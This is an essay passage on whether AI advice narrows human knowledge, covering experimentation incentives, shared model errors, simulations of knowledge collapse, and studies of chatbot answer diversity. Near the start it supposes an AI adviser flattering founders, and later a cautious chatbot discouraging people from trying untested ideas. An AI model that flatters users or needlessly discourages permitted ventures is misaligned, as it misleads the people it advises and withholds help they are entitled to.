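This problem is older than AI. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites economic research on collective experimentation from the 1990s onward. Usually, everyone would prefer somebody else to go first, and patents and research grants exist partly to reward those who do. Overconfidence probably helps too, since founders who overrate their chances run trials that benefit others. An AI adviser could discourage these trials by telling founders their actual chances, or might keep them going through flattery.

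The example assumes that others see the result and can copy it. The table shows how the other 99 people's expected gain changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Expected gain to the others |
|---|---|
| Everyone sees the result and can copy it | 19.8 |
| A good idea looks like a failure half the time | 9.9 |
| A bad idea looks like a success 10% of the time, and everyone switches to it once | 10.9 |
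| Only three people hear about the result | 0.6 |
| Nobody can copy the idea | 0 |
| Someone else would have tried it anyway | 0 |

The trial is worth making if just four other people can learn from it, since each gains 0.2 on average. The argument therefore works even when few people hear the result, but not when the idea stays secret or suits only one person. Competition can also shrink the gain. If the dental software founder wins clinics because no rival charges by results, that advantage disappears once rivals copy the plan, although the clinics may still benefit. If a failed trial could hurt other people, as with a risky laboratory experiment, the expected loss is more than 0.7.

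The last row of the table matters most for judging AI. A cautious chatbot does harm when it discourages the only person who would have tried an idea, but not when plenty of other enthusiasts are already trying it.

Conventional advice is sometimes wrong even for the person who receives it. Someone who will make the same choice again can benefit from their own trial by an average of 0.2 per later choice, and four later choices are enough to justify the trial. A founder who sets prices every year should therefore get different advice from someone who can choose only once.

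### Many people, one mistake

Human advisers also favor the familiar, but they don't all do so at the same times or for the same reasons. Suppose 100 people ask about an untried idea that would work. If each asks a different, independent adviser with a 5% chance of recommending it, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one person gets a recommendation to try it (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If they all ask one model that also has a 5% chance of recommending it but gives everyone the same answer, that chance is only 5%. An average of five people get the recommendation in both cases, but with the model, usually nobody gets it and occasionally everyone does.

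Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If nine independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If nine copies of a model are each right 80% of the time but always make the same mistakes, their majority is still right only 80% of the time.

Human advisers are never fully independent of one another, because they go to the same business schools and read the same articles, and chatbots sometimes disagree. But the large overlap between the answers of models from different companies suggests that chatbots are substantially less independent than human advisers.

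Sourati and colleagues cite research in which groups of people who reason differently outperformed groups of the most able individuals. They also cite work suggesting that decisions in a complex system can get worse when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is the best available. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, using a mathematical model of systems that pool people's beliefs. In their model, systems trained on local or specialized data improved learning in every setting they considered. Replacing these with a single global system made people's beliefs less accurate about at least one thing.

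A mistake that everyone makes is also harder to notice. If none of the clinics' suppliers charge by results, they can't compare their profits with those of a supplier that does.

### Could knowledge itself shrink?

Peterson calls the long-run danger knowledge collapse, a gradual narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for. Peterson explores it by simulating 25 people trying to learn the shape of a bell-like curve, which represents everything there is to know.

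In each round, a person can pay full price for a sample from anywhere on the curve, pay less for a sample from AI, or do nothing. AI samples come only from the middle, within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which leaves out more than 40% of the curve. The latest 100 samples form the public's picture of the truth. People earn more for samples that improve this picture, and they learn from earlier rounds which kind of sample is worth buying.

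Peterson measures how far the public's picture is from the truth on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as others, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper. Peterson reports the last two as 2.3 and 3.2 times further from the truth than the first, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.

The damage keeps growing only because each new generation in the simulation assumes that the previous generation knew everything there is to know. Without that assumption, the public loses the knowledge at the edges of the curve once, and the loss then stops growing. The damage is also smaller if people quickly notice that rare knowledge is valuable, and it is minimal if AI covers everything within two standard deviations of the mean. The simulation therefore explains well how easily obtained, typical answers could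 narrow what people know, but it can't show how much real models leave out.

In the model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, advice can be right for every person who receives it and still do harm. When a doctor works through a hard case, the effort helps the patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. An AI that supplies the diagnosis helps the patient just as well, so the doctor makes less effort and adds less. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, give a simplified version:

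next period's knowledge = (1 − δ)G + λe

G is the current stock of shared knowledge, δ is the fraction that fades each period, e is people's average effort, and λ is how much each unit of effort adds. The stock settles at G = λe/δ, where effort adds as much knowledge as fades. If λ and δ are both 0.1, cutting effort from 0.8 to 0.4 eventually lowers the stock from 0.8 to 0.4. But effort is less rewarding when people share less knowledge, so they may cut it again, and the stock can slide toward zero.

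In the full model, this happens only if people cut their effort sharply and the AI is accurate enough. Society can then be better off with a moderately accurate AI than with a very accurate one. Better ways of sharing what people learn always help.

Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured how sharply people cut their effort, although the whole result depends on it. People might also spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they learn. The best-known evidence on sharing is that questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. That could mean programmers share less, or that they now work through the same problems in private chats and company documents. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in the model are identical and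 their generations don't overlap, which leaves out the elders who pass knowledge on.

The same logic applies to untried business plans and research ideas, though neither model is specifically about them. A founder who accepts a chatbot's answer instead of running a trial produces no results for other founders to learn from.

### Do chatbots offer less than a web search?

*What and Whose Knowledge* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to measure the range of what chatbots tell people. It compares web search with 27 AI systems released between late 2022 and 2025. The researchers gave the systems 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, from democracy to K-pop. They split 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning.

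They measure variety as the number of equally common claims that would produce it. Two claims that each appear half the time score 2, while two that split 90–10 score about 1.4. The top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110 on average, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model.

Search was 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 about 16% less varied than search. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reverses the comparison and puts GPT-5 at least 18.7% less varied than Google. The true gap is probably larger than either figure, because the sample of web pages was less complete than the samples from the models.

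The study's results are more encouraging than its publicity suggests. Variety rose over the three years in every model family except Qwen, with especially large gains for GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Wright and colleagues measured the range of claims within each model's own answers, so this rise is compatible with the finding that models from different companies have become more alike. Giving the models web pages to use also increased variety considerably, but larger models offered less variety than smaller ones.

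Web pages may stop helping if AI writes more of them. *RAG Collapse* (2026) warns that a person who asks ChatGPT for the best films and then writes an article about them adds the model's answer to the web, and that AI-writing detectors would not catch this. It acknowledges that writers who all rely on the top Google results create the same problem without AI, though more slowly and at greater cost.

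The Copenhagen comparison is weak evidence about any one user, since hardly anyone reads 40 web pages or asks the same question 200 ways. Wright and colleagues also didn't check whether the claims were true, so some of the web's extra variety may be false. And a source can give a wide range of facts about a topic without recommending an unusual course of action.

### When each side's best choice makes things worse

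Conventional behavior can also spread because people adapt to one another. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) models this in scientific publishing. In the model, researchers choose between exploratory research and research designed to get accepted, and AI makes the latter easier to produce. Reviewers choose between checking papers carefully and relying on superficial signs of quality.

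In their main example, acceptance is worth 1, exploratory research costs 0.2 and acceptance-oriented research costs 0.1. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of acceptance-oriented ones, while superficial reviewers reverse these rates. An author's average payoff is the chance of acceptance minus the cost.

| | Careful review | Superficial review |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory research | 0.45 | 0.25 |
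| Acceptance-oriented research | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Authors do better with acceptance-oriented research once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial. Reviewers face a growing number of acceptance-oriented papers, and do better with superficial reviews once more than half of authors write such papers. A community can therefore settle into either of two stable states, where nobody gains by changing alone, depending on where it starts.

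The acceptance rate is 65% in both states, so counting publications reveals no difference. But if an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an acceptance-oriented one 0.6, the average value per submission is 0.65 in the careful state and 0.39 in the superficial one. Liu and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration. When they assumed that an acceptance-oriented paper was worth 1.2, the superficial state had the higher average, at 0.78.

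They describe the game as a warning about a possible mechanism, not a forecast. AI-assisted grant proposals are slightly less distinctive, which is what the early stages might look like, but nobody has yet estimated the model's payoffs from real data. The game suggests that a temporary reward for careful reviewing could have a lasting effect if it continues until enough authors return to exploratory work. In the main example, a permanent program of independent checks would have to cover more than 75% of submissions to guarantee a recovery.

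### Will variety recover?

Sourati and colleagues expect AI to narrow human thought if nothing changes. Models favor common patterns, people absorb those patterns and use them in their own writing, and developers train the next models on that writing. Schools and books have also made people more alike, but a reader still has to adapt what a book teaches, whereas a chatbot can supply the finished reasoning. Sourati and colleagues wrote an opinion piece, however, and they acknowledge that there are no long-term studies of people who rely on AI.

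Some of the evidence concerns style more than substance. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes Sourati and colleagues' later analysis of more than 880,000 texts. The analysis found that language models make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. This similarity could hide clues to a writer's personality or health, but the finding doesn't show that people have given up any ideas.

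Other researchers expect culture to remain diverse. *AI与人* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, who notes that new, smaller cultures have kept emerging even as globalization has reduced the number of languages. He adds that people want to be distinctive and that many already avoid words that sound like AI. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) argues that when AI makes knowledge more uniform within each field, that knowledge may become easier to combine across fields, but only if people use the technology that way.

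The desire to stand out will probably restore variety in wording sooner than in choices. Readers can spot a phrase that sounds like a chatbot, and a writer can easily replace it. A founder who rewrites a chatbot's business plan in a livelier style may still keep its subscription pricing. In Peterson's simulation, people went back to rare knowledge when they could see its benefits, but people can't see the results of an idea that nobody has tried.
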